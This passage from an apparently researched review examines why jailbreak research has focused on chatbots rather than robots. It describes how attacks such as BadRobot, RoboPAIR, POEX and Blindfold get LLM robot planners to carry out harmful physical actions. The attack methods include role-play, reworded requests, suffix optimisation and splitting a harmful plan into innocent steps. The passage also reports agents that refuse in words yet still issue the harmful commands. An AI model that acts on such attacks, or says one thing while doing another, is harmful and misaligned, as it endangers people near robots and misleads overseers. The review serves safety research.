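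Simulators are the main evidence against a shortage of robots as the explanation. AI2-THOR dates from 2017, requires no robot, and was available throughout the period when chat jailbreaks took off. Liu and colleagues used it for a benchmark with 8,100 jailbroken instructions, and Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments in it, using attacks that were already public. If a shortage of robots were the main obstacle, researchers should have turned to simulated jailbreaks early and in large numbers. Yet the table contains only eleven attacks, and four of them involved real robots, a surprisingly high share if hardware is what keeps researchers away.

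Using a simulator still takes work. Liu and colleagues had to build an adapter before their VLMs could act in AI2-THOR. Even then, four of their five agents carried out only 64% to 70% of harmless instructions, and the fifth carried out less than 5%. Chatbot experiments have no comparable loss, because the chatbot's answer is the result. The engineering needed to get a working agent therefore seems to explain the focus on chat models better than the price of a robot does. This explanation would be weaker if embodied jailbreak studies stayed rare even after researchers could download a reliable simulated agent as easily as a chat model.

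### Shared tests and automatic judges

HarmBench and JailbreakBench gave chat research a common set of tests. HarmBench measures whether automated attacks can make a model produce specified harmful behaviour, and JailbreakBench measures whether adversarial prompts get past a chat model's refusals. A researcher with a new attack can take the requests from one of these benchmarks, as Azulay and colleagues did, have a judge model score the answers, and compare the result with earlier attacks.

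Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026) introduced *RoboJailBench*, a jailbreak benchmark for embodied agents. They credit the two chat benchmarks with replacing improvised tests, and complain that studies of embodied attacks and defences still relied on small datasets made for each study. Robey and colleagues, for example, compiled three new datasets of harmful tasks for their three systems, and built the one for the driving model around seven video clips. A success rate on those clips can't be compared directly with one from a simulated kitchen.

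Liu, Guo and colleagues come closest to stating that benchmarks determine what gets studied, though they are discussing only embodied research. They attribute the many papers on attacking vision and action partly to the popularity of VLA research and partly to how easy it is to build quantitative benchmarks for those attacks. The same reasoning should apply to the choice between studying chatbots and studying robots, where the difference in convenience is greater, but this is an inference.

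Benchmarks also can't explain how chat research got its lead, because according to Robey and colleagues, people created the chat benchmarks in response to the growing number of attacks. Benchmarks more plausibly explain why the lead lasted. This explanation is becoming testable, because embodied researchers have had AGENTSAFE since June 2025 and RoboJailBench since May 2026. If embodied jailbreaks are still rare in a couple of years, a lack of benchmarks was probably not the reason.

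### The number of users

Far more people use chatbots than robots controlled by language models, so a chat jailbreak has more potential victims and attackers. This may explain why most jailbreak research has been done on chat-style models, but it is an inference, as the researchers who describe the gap don't give it as a reason.

Demand from large companies may help explain the focus on chat models, though the evidence is indirect. Robey and colleagues note that the PAIR attack is widely used to test production models, including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. A researcher who publishes a chat attack can expect large companies to use it. Robot makers may also want to test their products with such attacks, but there are fewer of these companies and their products reach fewer people.

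Research on agents doesn't follow deployment very closely. Hossain and colleagues found that only 12% of the 85 papers they examined dealt with agents that use tools, even though companies were adopting such agents rapidly. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the most common target in Liu, Guo and colleagues' collection, although very few people have one at home. If the number of users were decisive, tool-using agents should have attracted much more work and VLAs much less. Novelty and ease of measurement seem to matter at least as much.

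### Testing for accidents instead of attacks

The best-documented cause is how robotics researchers have tested for safety. Liu and colleagues write that benchmarks for embodied VLM agents mostly measured whether a robot completed its task, coped with new situations and tolerated noise. Early safety tests covered collisions and hazard detection. Later ones, such as SafeAgentBench, covered safe planning, but Liu and colleagues say most still left out attackers. Yeke and colleagues say the same of the benchmarks they reviewed, and Robey and colleagues found that some work on language-model planners for robots addressed safety but none of it considered jailbreaks.

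All of these papers introduced an attack or a benchmark, so the researchers had a reason to emphasise the gap. Still, their accounts agree, and anyone can check what the older benchmarks measured.

The difference matters because a robot can do well on a test of avoiding accidents without being able to resist an attacker. It might notice that it is about to empty a glass over a laptop, but still do it for an attacker who keeps rewording the instruction.

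It is less clear that the older benchmarks held back jailbreak research on robots, since researchers have found them fairly easy to convert. Wang and colleagues ran jailbreaks on tasks from SafeAgentBench. Yeke and colleagues took 100 images from each of five existing robotics and driving datasets and had a Gemini model write one harmful and one harmless goal for each image. Conversion would have been possible in 2023 too, though it would have taken more manual work because models were worse at this. The benchmarks look more like a result of what roboticists worried about, which was mostly robots bumping into things. They would be a more convincing cause if there were evidence that researchers had tried to study robot jailbreaks early and given up because they lacked a suitable test.

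### AgentHarm: tools but no body

Software agents, which are models that can call tools such as a search engine or an email program, fall between chatbots and robots. AgentHarm gives such an agent a set of custom tools and a harmful task that takes several steps, then measures whether it completes the task when the request comes with a jailbreak prompt. AgentHarm appeared in October 2024, the same month as RoboPAIR and three months after BadRobot, so it did not precede this work on robots.

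A benchmark that requires an agent to complete a task is harder for the attacker than a chat benchmark, because an agent that agrees to help can still fail by calling the wrong tool or forgetting a step. Like a planner with a robot API, the agent has to turn an instruction into a sequence of available commands.

Tool use also reveals failures that a chat test would miss. Mia and colleagues ran three attacks on AgentHarm tasks and checked the agent's plans, memory and tool calls as well as its final answer. They found that a defence can block the unsafe answer while the earlier steps remain unsafe, so a judge that reads only the final answer would record a successful defence. Similarly, a robot could refuse a request after it had already poured water over a keyboard.

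Chat research is quite useful at this intermediate stage. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers and estimates that about two in five attacks on agents either carry over unchanged from the underlying model or become stronger once the model has tools and memory. About half are specific to agents, so testing only the chat model would miss them.

AgentHarm has limits even as a test of software agents. Mia and colleagues point out that it is only in English, leaves out attacks spread over several turns, and depends on custom tools. For robots, the larger omission is the physical world, since an AgentHarm agent doesn't have to find a cup in a camera image, work out whether its arm can reach it, or carry water to a desk without spilling it.

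The wider literature on software agents does little to fill these gaps. Shahriar and colleagues found that it covers text and code much better than images. Of the 85 papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed, 56 concern the agent's inputs, including prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only four concern its subsequent actions, such as misusing a tool.

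## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse when it controls a machine?

A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation often does not refuse them when it controls a machine. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o attempted 12% of a set of harmful tasks as a chatbot, but 74% of the corresponding tasks when it controlled a web browser. There are three possible explanations, each with some evidence. The model may not recognise the danger, it may recognise the danger but act anyway, or it may have to answer in a format, such as a list of commands, that bypasses the refusal it would have written in prose.

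### Harm that is not in the words

A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful wherever someone types it. The people who rate a chatbot's answers can therefore judge most harm from the words, and so can a model trained on their ratings. But the command "walk forward" is harmless in an empty corridor and harmful if a child is standing in front of the robot. The words are the same in both cases, so training a model to refuse certain kinds of text shouldn't be expected to help.

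*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the guardrail benchmark, draws a similar distinction between "ignite the curtain", which is obviously dangerous, and "microwave an egg", which is dangerous because of what happens to the egg. It calls the second kind of instruction a physical jailbreak, though there may be no refusal to overcome. The egg example also differs from the child in the corridor, because anyone who knows about eggs and microwaves can see the danger from the instruction alone, while no amount of knowledge would show from "walk forward" that someone is in the way.

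The difference from chat is a matter of degree. Chat requests can also be ambiguous, since a question about lethal doses may come from a nurse or a poisoner. An order to attack someone with a knife is as easy to recognise as harmful when given to a robot as it is in chat. If the argument were a complete explanation, robot planners would refuse openly malicious orders about as reliably as chatbots do, and would fail only when the danger depends on physics or the robot's surroundings.

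### Can a planner that knows the scene judge the danger?

One objection is that a robot's planner has more information than the words of the command. If it can detect the child and has learned that collisions hurt people, it can infer that the robot should not walk forward.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this with a framework called SAFEL. SAFEL gives the model a household instruction and a written description of the scene, so a misread camera image can't explain a failure. In 541 scenarios, the instruction is openly malicious and the model should refuse. In another 402, the instruction is ordinary but the scene contains a hazard, and the model should accept and plan around it. For example, if asked to toast a sandwich in flammable wrapping, it should plan to remove the wrapping first. The model writes the plan in a formal planning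 language, and a program simulates the steps to check whether they reach the safe goal.

| Model | Malicious instructions refused | Ordinary instructions accepted | Plans that safely reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.3% | 100% | 44.75% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 100% | 41.75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8% | 100% | 26.25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.8% | 100% | 20.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.1% | 100% | 0% |

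The models distinguished malicious requests from ordinary housework almost perfectly, but mostly failed to do the housework safely. Not all of these failures were dangerous. About 12% of o1's plans contained grammar errors, which would keep them from running and therefore from causing harm. Missing steps, which affected 34% of o1's plans, are more worrying. This category includes plans that leave the wrapping on, but it may also include plans that omit steps with no bearing on safety.

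Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the table, refused 99.1% of malicious instructions but scored under 1% when Son and colleagues asked it to state the conditions and effects of the actions involved. It probably reacted to the wording of the instructions, since it can hardly have worked out the consequences. However, the formal language may have made its understanding of physics look worse than it was.

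The objection is right in principle, since the better models did plan around many hazards, but a description of the scene was not enough to make them reliable. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. But SAFEL's scene descriptions state the relevant facts, which a robot would have to detect for itself.

### BadRobot

SAFEL's high refusal rates come from asking a model whether to accept an instruction. *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2024) attacked planners by asking them to produce commands, and the planners refused openly malicious orders much less often. The researchers wrote 277 requests for harmful physical actions, in categories such as physical harm, privacy violations and sabotage. Their planner returned structured answers with one field for the spoken reply and another for the robot's commands. The attacker had only black-box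 access, by voice.

The attack has three versions, each aimed at a different weakness. The first, a contextual jailbreak, puts the request in a role-play written for a robot, so that the model abandons its restrictions but still issues commands. The second exploits what Zhang and colleagues call safety misalignment, in which a model may refuse in the reply field but fill in the command field anyway. Models sometimes did this unprompted, and the attacker makes it more likely by insisting on a complete, structured answer. The third, conceptual deception, describes a harmful act in more innocent terms. In one example, the model refused an order to poison someone but agreed when the order described only the movement that would do it.

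The table shows the share of requests for which the planner issued a harmful action, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Direct request | Contextual jailbreak | Safety misalignment | Conceptual deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 25% | 83% | 66% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 88% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| Yi-vision | 49% | 79% | 65% | 74% |

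GPT-4o resisted the role-play much better than GPT-4-turbo did. Its main weakness was refusing a request in words while still acting on it. Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks succeeded less often than using no jailbreak. On GPT-4-turbo, five families of these jailbreaks succeeded only 1% to 14% of the time, largely because the model took on the role in the prompt and stopped behaving as a robot.

The results for direct requests fit the argument about wording quite well. With no attack, GPT-4-turbo complied with 79% of sabotage requests but only 24% of requests for physical harm, 3% of privacy violations and 1% of pornographic requests. It probably refused most often on the subjects that chat training covers most thoroughly, whereas a request to break or misuse a household object may not sound like a forbidden topic.

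Conceptual deception fits it less well. The reworded poisoning order still mentioned the poison, so a careful reader could have spotted the danger without seeing the room. This shows that a model can miss a harmful consequence when the order doesn't name the crime, but it doesn't test whether the model can judge a command like "walk forward", whose danger depends entirely on the scene.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked four published systems. Code as Policies writes Python programs for a robot working at a table. In a test of only ten requests, the attacks on it succeeded about 60 percentage points more often than direct requests. ProgPrompt plans household chores, and VoxPoser plans movements for a simulated arm. Visual Programming edits and labels images and has no body, so we can learn little about robots from attacks on it.

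The physical test connected GPT-4-turbo to two robot arms, a UR3e and a smaller myCobot 280, with a depth camera and speech recognition. It used five requests from each of seven categories. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57% of trials under attack (about 24 of 35), compared with 22.85% of trials with direct requests (about 8 of 35). To count as a success, the arm had to make the movements the command called for, not just produce a written plan, but it didn't have to cause an actual injury or complete a theft.

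In BadRobot, direct requests to GPT-4o succeeded 24% of the time, which seems high for that model. But Zhang and colleagues did not put the same requests to it in an ordinary chat, so their results can't show how much of the problem comes from controlling a robot. Better evidence for that comparison comes from studies of agents with a web browser or other software tools.

### The same model as a chatbot and as a software agent

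Kumar and colleagues' figures of 12% and 74% come from tests of 100 harmful behaviours, each with a chat version and a browser version. The paired requests are similar but not identical. For example, if the chat version asks for a fraudulent email, the browser version asks the agent to write it in a webmail page and send it. GPT-4o judged most of the results, and an attempt counted even if it would not have achieved the harm.

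The gap varied widely by model. As browser agents, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo attempted 74% and 67% of the tasks when asked directly. Gemini 1.5, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 22% to 25%, and o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 10% to 13%. Summaries of this work tend to cite only the GPT-4o figure, which makes the problem look more uniform than it was.

Kumar and colleagues tested two simple explanations. To see whether long inputs weaken refusal, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the chat requests, which made a difference only for Gemini. They also gave the chat models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and the models remained about as safe as before. They suspect that developers had trained models to refuse in chat and in simple tool use, but not in the longer and messier situations that agents work in.

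In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the components of the same agent software. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, three times each, both as a chatbot and as a web agent. It refused all 30 times as a chatbot, but as a web agent it refused 16 times and completed the harmful task 10 times (33.3%). Their headline jailbreak rate of 46.6% is higher because it counts every run without a refusal.

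They then added the agent's components to the chatbot one by one:

- Placing the user's goal in the system prompt, where a developer's standing instructions normally go, removed 2 of the 30 refusals.
- Having the model also choose its actions one step at a time removed 6 more. Planning all the steps in advance removed only 3.
- Adding the history of its actions and what it saw on each page removed another 6.

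The agent software also rephrases the user's request before the model acts on it, and switching this off restored 4 refusals. With only ten requests, one unusual request can shift a result by three runs, so the ranking of these effects is uncertain. The step-by-step result matters most for robots, which also act in small steps and receive a new observation after each. The model has little reason to refuse a step such as picking up a cup when it considers that step alone.

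Chiang and colleagues ran most of their tests on mock-up websites. On real websites, outright refusals fell to 3 out of 30, but completed harmful tasks also fell, to 1 out of 30, because the agent struggled with the more complicated pages.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) sent the same harmful requests to the same model in two formats, so rewording of the requests can't explain the difference in results. Refusals fell from 58% in the chatbot format to 3% in the agent format, which adds a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of tools. However, a chatbot told to send an email may reply that it has no way to send one, and counting such replies as safety refusals makes chatbots look safer than they are. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as a safety refusal only if the model objects to the harm.

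### Refusing and acting at the same time

Kumar and colleagues found agents that apologised for being unable to help and then clicked the button anyway, much as BadRobot's planner refused in one field and acted in the other. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for this behaviour in six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had tools for work in areas such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused in text. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt included an instruction to check that each action was authorised.

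That is a minority of the about 4,500 jailbreak attempts the design included with that prompt. The cases are also less paradoxical than they sound, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, after all the tool calls had ended. A model that fetched patient records and then declined to share them would count. In a third of the runs, a monitor blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, which may have prompted some refusals. A late refusal can still keep private records from the user, but it can't undo a robot's movement.

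Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the failure more directly. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for chat and others for a model with tools, and counted how many of the requests a model refused in chat produced an unsafe tool call. Without any jailbreak wording, the share among five open models ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen had refused more of the harmful requests in chat than Command R (75% versus 67%), so the chat refusal rate was a poor guide to how safely a model used tools.

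Command R's 10% seems to reflect infrequent tool use rather than caution. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

### Looking for danger inside the model

A model's behaviour alone can't show whether it failed to detect a danger or detected it and acted anyway. Some researchers therefore examine the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text.

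Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect physical danger from these numbers. It estimates the probability that an instruction is unsafe as σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state at the end of the instruction, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. They used 600 tasks from SafeAgentBench: 300 safe, 113 with openly dangerous wording, and 187 with harmless wording but a dangerous result.

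A probe trained only on openly dangerous wording caught 20% to 33% of the tasks whose danger was physical. A probe trained on both kinds of danger caught 79% to 82%, with false alarms on 12% to 14% of safe tasks. The two kinds of danger also lay in different directions in the hidden states. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, these directions were about 76 degrees apart, compared with an average of 60 degrees when Wang and colleagues divided the unsafe tasks at random. Physical danger seems to be represented partly separately from dangerous wording, which would help explain why training a model to react to dangerous wording does not make it react to physical danger.

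These scores overstate the probe's ability, because a classifier that only counted words was right 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore built a harder set from pairs of objects and places that are dangerous only in certain combinations, so individual words don't show which instructions are dangerous. On combinations missing from its training data, the probe ranked a dangerous instruction above a safe one about 72% of the time. A control probe, trained on labels unrelated to physics, did so 40% of the time.

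They also asked models whether each of 2,000 instructions from this set was safe. The models missed few dangerous instructions but called 71% to 89% of the safe ones unsafe, which would make a robot useless. Averaged over safe and dangerous instructions, the models were right 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 67% for the probe. The hidden states therefore contain some information about physical danger that the models' answers don't use well.

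This is only weak evidence that models recognise physical danger and ignore it. A probe can show that researchers can extract the information from a model, but not that the model uses it to make decisions. At 67% accuracy, the probe also misses many dangers. Its input is only the instruction, without an image or description of the scene, so it cannot detect whether someone is standing in the robot's way.

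### Unrecognised, ignored or bypassed?

When the harm is obvious from the request, failure to recognise it can't be the main reason a model complies when controlling a machine, because the models in Gupta and colleagues' comparison had refused the same requests in chat. Gupta and colleagues tested whether the change of setting weakens the model's internal signal for refusal. They located the signal by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

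The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Danger therefore seems to produce a weaker response inside the model when it has to act than when it chats. When Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models, which suggests that the weaker signal is not the only cause. In Gemma 90% disappeared, though it had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the improvement came from models making no call, and between 80% and 96% of the calls they still made were unsafe.

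The signal may also be something other than refusal, since removing it made three models refuse less, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording, as well as the tools themselves, may have contributed to the unsafe calls.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) supports the bypass explanation. Its agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task in their ordinary form. When given an explicit safety-reasoning step and the option to refuse, both agents refused over 90% of harmful tasks and still completed nearly all harmless ones. Because the method adds these two changes together, it doesn't show which mattered more. A missing refusal option can't explain BadRobot, whose planner could leave the command field empty and sometimes did. There the problem seems to be that a model can write a refusal without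 treating it as a decision about the commands.

The defences Zhang and colleagues tried suggest that the weaknesses BadRobot exploits have different causes. On LLaVA-1.5, checking the spoken reply against the commands cut the success rate of safety misalignment attacks from 36% to 21%, but barely affected conceptual deception, which fell from 60% to 58%. Training the model on experience from a virtual environment, to improve its grasp of consequences, cut conceptual deception from 60% to 49%, but safety misalignment rose slightly from 36% to 38% and the contextual jailbreak rose from 40% to 46%.

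## What has to change in a chatbot attack before it can move a robot?

A chatbot attack succeeds when the model writes something harmful. To move a robot, the attack must also get the model to write commands the robot supports, in an order that works, for objects that are present. Robey and colleagues measured the difference by testing PAIR, the original chatbot attack, and RoboPAIR, their adaptation of it for robots, on their three systems. RoboPAIR succeeded every time, while PAIR failed most of the time.

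### PAIR and RoboPAIR

In PAIR, an attacker model writes prompts and a judge model rates the target's answers. The attacker uses each prompt, answer and rating to write its next prompt. PAIR doesn't need the target's weights, and its prompts are ordinary sentences.

Robey and colleagues give two reasons why PAIR works badly on robots. First, its prompts tend to ask for information instead of actions. A chatbot judge can give the highest score to a story in which a character explains how to build a bomb, but getting a robot to tell that story doesn't make the robot move. Second, the answers often don't fit the robot or its surroundings. Even when PAIR gets a planner to write code, the code may call a function that the robot lacks or fail to account for a barrier in the robot's path.

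RoboPAIR keeps the loop and makes three changes:

- The attacker's instructions include the robot's list of commands and some examples of harmful actions.
- The judge's instructions tell it to consider whether the answer contains code.
- A fourth model, the syntax checker, rates from 1 to 10 whether the functions in the answer exist in the robot's API.

PAIR and RoboPAIR both often use fiction, but PAIR tends to ask for a story, while RoboPAIR tends to ask for the commands that would act it out. RoboPAIR's loop stops early only if the scores from the judge and the syntax checker both reach their thresholds, which Robey and colleagues set at 10. The syntax checker only compares functions with the robot's API, so it can't detect a wall in the robot's way.

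For each system, Robey and colleagues chose seven harmful actions and tried each one five times with every method. Two of the methods need no algorithm. In simple re-asking, the attacker waits for a refusal, then asks again without the details that made the request sound harmful. If a robot dog refuses to deliver a bomb, the attacker asks it just to walk forward and sit down. The template method puts the request inside a fixed, hand-written jailbreak. The table shows successes out of 35 attempts.

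| System | Direct request | Simple re-asking | Template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins (driving model) | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal (wheeled robot, GPT-4o) | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Go2 (robot dog, GPT-3.5) | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

Robey and colleagues could not be certain which GPT version the Go2 used, so they also developed the attacks on GPT-4. PAIR then succeeded 13 times, and RoboPAIR succeeded 35 times, as it had before.

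The standard for a successful attack differed between systems. Dolphins only had to write a dangerous plan. The Jackal's planner had to take the requested actions, though in the published example of the bomb task, the last action was naming a place for the bomb. Only the Go2 had to perform every action physically.

PAIR's results were very uneven. All five of its successes on the Jackal came from one task, covert surveillance. On Dolphins, a direct request to ignore a stop sign worked every time, while PAIR worked in two of five attempts. Rewriting a request with a method designed for chatbots can evidently make it less effective on a system that would have complied with the original.

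Robey and colleagues did not test RoboPAIR's three changes separately. But RoboPAIR's first prompt usually succeeded on Dolphins, so the attacker's better instructions probably mattered more there than feedback from the judge or the syntax checker.

### Was the adapted attack necessary?

RoboPAIR succeeded in all 105 attempts, but simply asking again succeeded in 101. Robey and colleagues ask whether algorithms like theirs are necessary. They conclude that the three systems can't withstand even thinly veiled requests, and suspect the same is true of many robots already in use.

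Re-asking leaves the attacker to work out which innocent-sounding movements add up to the harm. This is easy when the task is to carry something a metre and sit down. When the task was for the Jackal to hide and watch people, re-asking worked in two of five attempts, while RoboPAIR worked every time. RoboPAIR's main advantage may be that it automates this work, and most of the tasks were too simple to show it.

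Hand-written attacks also worked better when they used knowledge of the robot. Robey and colleagues got the Go2 to reveal its hidden instructions, which list 24 functions, and added suitable function calls to their attack template. This raised the template's successes from 31 to 35. They could also get the robot to call one of these functions, which switches off obstacle avoidance, and then walk into whatever was in front of it.

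The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and later tests don't show a consistent advantage for RoboPAIR either. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues ran it against simulated household agents. They used the simulator's final state to detect harm where possible and a GPT-4o judge elsewhere. RoboPAIR caused the harmful outcome for 49.66% of instructions with GPT-4o as the planner and 52.24% with DeepSeek-V3.2. BadRobot's fixed role-play template succeeded more often on GPT-4o (55.29%) and less often on DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.48%).

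These rates are not directly comparable with 35 out of 35, because the GPT-4o agent completed only 64.77% of safe tasks. Wang and colleagues also give no rate for the harmful instructions in their original wording, so it isn't clear how many would have succeeded without a jailbreak.

Yeke and colleagues attacked a newer model built for robots, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. It accepted about 12% of harmful goals with no attack. RoboPAIR's success rate ranged from 17% to 81% over six datasets. Conceptual deception, the BadRobot method that just describes the harmful act in innocent terms, succeeded more often on every dataset, with rates from 29% to 99%. But the model could answer only "okay" or "deny", so the test measured whether it accepted a goal, not whether RoboPAIR could obtain usable code.

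RoboPAIR was clearly a large improvement on PAIR, but a much smaller one on methods a person could write by hand, at least against weakly protected planners.

### POEX: optimising for a plan that runs

Simple methods may work less well against a planner with explicit safety rules. In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this case after first checking how planners behave without such rules. They wrote 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks for a simulated robot arm and tested 20 models on them. The models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 because Lu and colleagues revised the paper in August 2025.

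With the default prompts of published robot planners, the models accepted 88% of the harmful instructions on average, without any jailbreak. For 76% of the instructions, they produced a harmful plan that looked executable. With a plain prompt that contained only a request to turn instructions into actions, they accepted 43% on average. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the default prompt, which gives the model the role of a code generator and includes examples of instructions with matching code. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 3% of harmful instructions with the plain prompt and 100% with the default one.

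An attacker would seldom need a jailbreak against one of these default planners. Robey and colleagues' systems, by contrast, complied with only 9 of 105 direct requests, although the prompts and tasks were different. Adding safety rules to the default planners' prompt lowered average acceptance to 39%, and Lu and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on planners with these rules.

They began with existing chat attacks, including GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the model's gradients to choose a suffix for the request that makes the answer begin with agreement. It got Ministral-8B, a small open model, to accept every harmful instruction, but only 54.67% of the instructions produced an executable harmful plan. The other plans contained errors such as steps in the wrong order or functions that did not exist.

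Lu and colleagues suspect that the model remains partly aware of the danger and that this makes it plan badly. They did not test this, and the odd tokens in the suffixes might disrupt planning by themselves. Adding the same suffixes to harmless instructions would help separate the two explanations.

POEX also searches for a suffix, ten tokens long, but has a different objective. Let d be the harmful instruction and s the suffix. The search minimises

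L(s) = −cos(h_safe(d + s), h_free(d)).

Here h_safe is the model's hidden state when its prompt contains the safety rules, and h_free is its hidden state under a permissive prompt. Both come from the last layer, at the end of the input. The cosine is largest when the two states point in the same direction. GCG pushes the model towards an agreeable opening, whereas POEX pushes it towards the state it would be in if it planned the task without the rules. That state is meant to produce a plan that is competent as well as compliant.

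POEX also replaces the judge with four model-based agents, which check in turn whether the planner accepted the instruction, whether the plan is harmful, whether its logic works, and whether it avoids needless steps. A plan scores 1 if it passes none of these checks and 5 if it passes all four. The search stops at a score of 4, because a harmful plan with a needless step can still run.

The table shows results for three planners with safety rules. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of harmful instructions the planner accepted, and the second is the percentage that produced an executable harmful plan.

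| Planner | Direct request | GCG | POEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 32.00 / 31.33 | 100.00 / 54.67 | 100.00 / 82.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.67 / 44.00 | 74.00 / 54.67 | 78.00 / 74.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.33 / 2.67 | 56.00 / 16.67 | 36.00 / 24.00 |

How often a model accepts instructions is a poor measure of an attack. On Llama-3-8B, GCG got the model to accept far more instructions than POEX did, but POEX produced more plans that could run, so anyone comparing the two by refusals alone would have picked the wrong attack.

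Li and colleagues classify POEX as a white-box attack because its search for suffixes needs gradients, but the suffixes also work on some closed models. Suffixes optimised on one open model raised the share of executable harmful plans from 8.67% to as much as 46.00% on GPT-4-Turbo, and from 4.00% to as much as 29.33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When an instruction counted as a success if any of three suffixes worked, the rates were 52.66% for GPT-4-Turbo and 33.33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

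All of these percentages come from judging written plans. Lu and colleagues also tested two real robots with GPT-4-Turbo as the planner, giving six harmful instructions by voice, each ten times on each robot. A Franka arm completed 33 of 60 attempts (55%), and a Unitree G1 humanoid completed 43 (72%). The arm broke a vase in 8 of 10 attempts but carried out a stabbing motion with a knife in only 2. Most failures were mechanical, such as a failed grasp, or came from locating the wrong object. With only six instructions, the difference between the robots is weak evidence of which type is more vulnerable.

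### Blindfold: giving the robot a finished plan

POEX still relies on the robot's own model to do the planning. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Blindfold, an attack that moves the planning to a language model on the attacker's computer. That model turns a harmful goal into a sequence of ordinary actions, which the attacker then gives to the robot. This is close to an automated version of simple re-asking. The attacker gets a single attempt and knows nothing about the target model's internals, but has seen the room beforehand.

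In a preliminary test, Huang and colleagues found that breaking up the goal was not always enough, because a planner with a safety check could sometimes infer the purpose from the sequence of steps. Inserting random steps got more requests past the check, but fewer of those requests then achieved the harmful outcome because the added steps disrupted the plan.

Blindfold therefore looks for the one step that contributes most to the harm. If π is the whole sequence, π₋ₜ is the same sequence without step t, and F is a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 given by the attacker's model, it chooses the step t with the largest value of

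F(π) − F(π₋ₜ).

In the laptop example, this step would be pouring, since walking to the desk and picking up the cup are harmless without it. Blindfold surrounds this step with plausible harmless actions instead of scattering random ones through the plan.

A rule-based verifier then checks the result against a map of the objects in the room and their positions. Every action has preconditions and effects. To pick up a cup, for example, the robot has to be near it and have its gripper free, and afterwards the gripper is occupied. The verifier checks the actions in order and updates the map after each one. If a precondition fails, the verifier reports which one to the attacker's model, which revises the plan. RoboPAIR's syntax checker, by contrast, would accept a plan to pick up two cups with one gripper, as long as the pick-up command exists.

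Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold on 187 instructions in the VirtualHome simulator, against planners with a safety check from Lu and colleagues. They report the share of instructions that got past the check and, among those, the share that achieved the intended outcome. The last number in each cell is the product of the two, which is the share of all instructions that ended in harm.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4o: past check / achieved / overall | Phi-4-14B: past check / achieved / overall |
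|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instruction | 27.4% / 26.4% / 7% | 29.7% / 12.2% / 4% |
| Blindfold without disguise | 59.8% / 80.1% / 48% | 61.0% / 49.2% / 30% |
| Blindfold without verifier | 88.4% / 41.9% / 37% | 95.9% / 19.3% / 19% |
| Full Blindfold | 93.2% / 77.6% / 72% | 98.1% / 46.9% / 46% |

The disguise mostly helps requests get past the safety check, and the verifier mostly helps them work afterwards. For GPT-4o, removing the verifier weakened the attack more overall than removing the disguise did, even though the attack without the verifier still got past the check 88.4% of the time. The exact level of the second measure is uncertain because Huang and colleagues' main text gives a range of 60.3% to 74.5% across all their models, which includes neither 77.6% nor 46.9%.

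Blindfold got past the check over 80% of the time on all eight models tested, while BadRobot and POEX stayed below 55% on open models and below 40% on closed ones. Each attack was limited to one attempt, and POEX had to use suffixes transferred from another model. These conditions favored an attack planned in advance.

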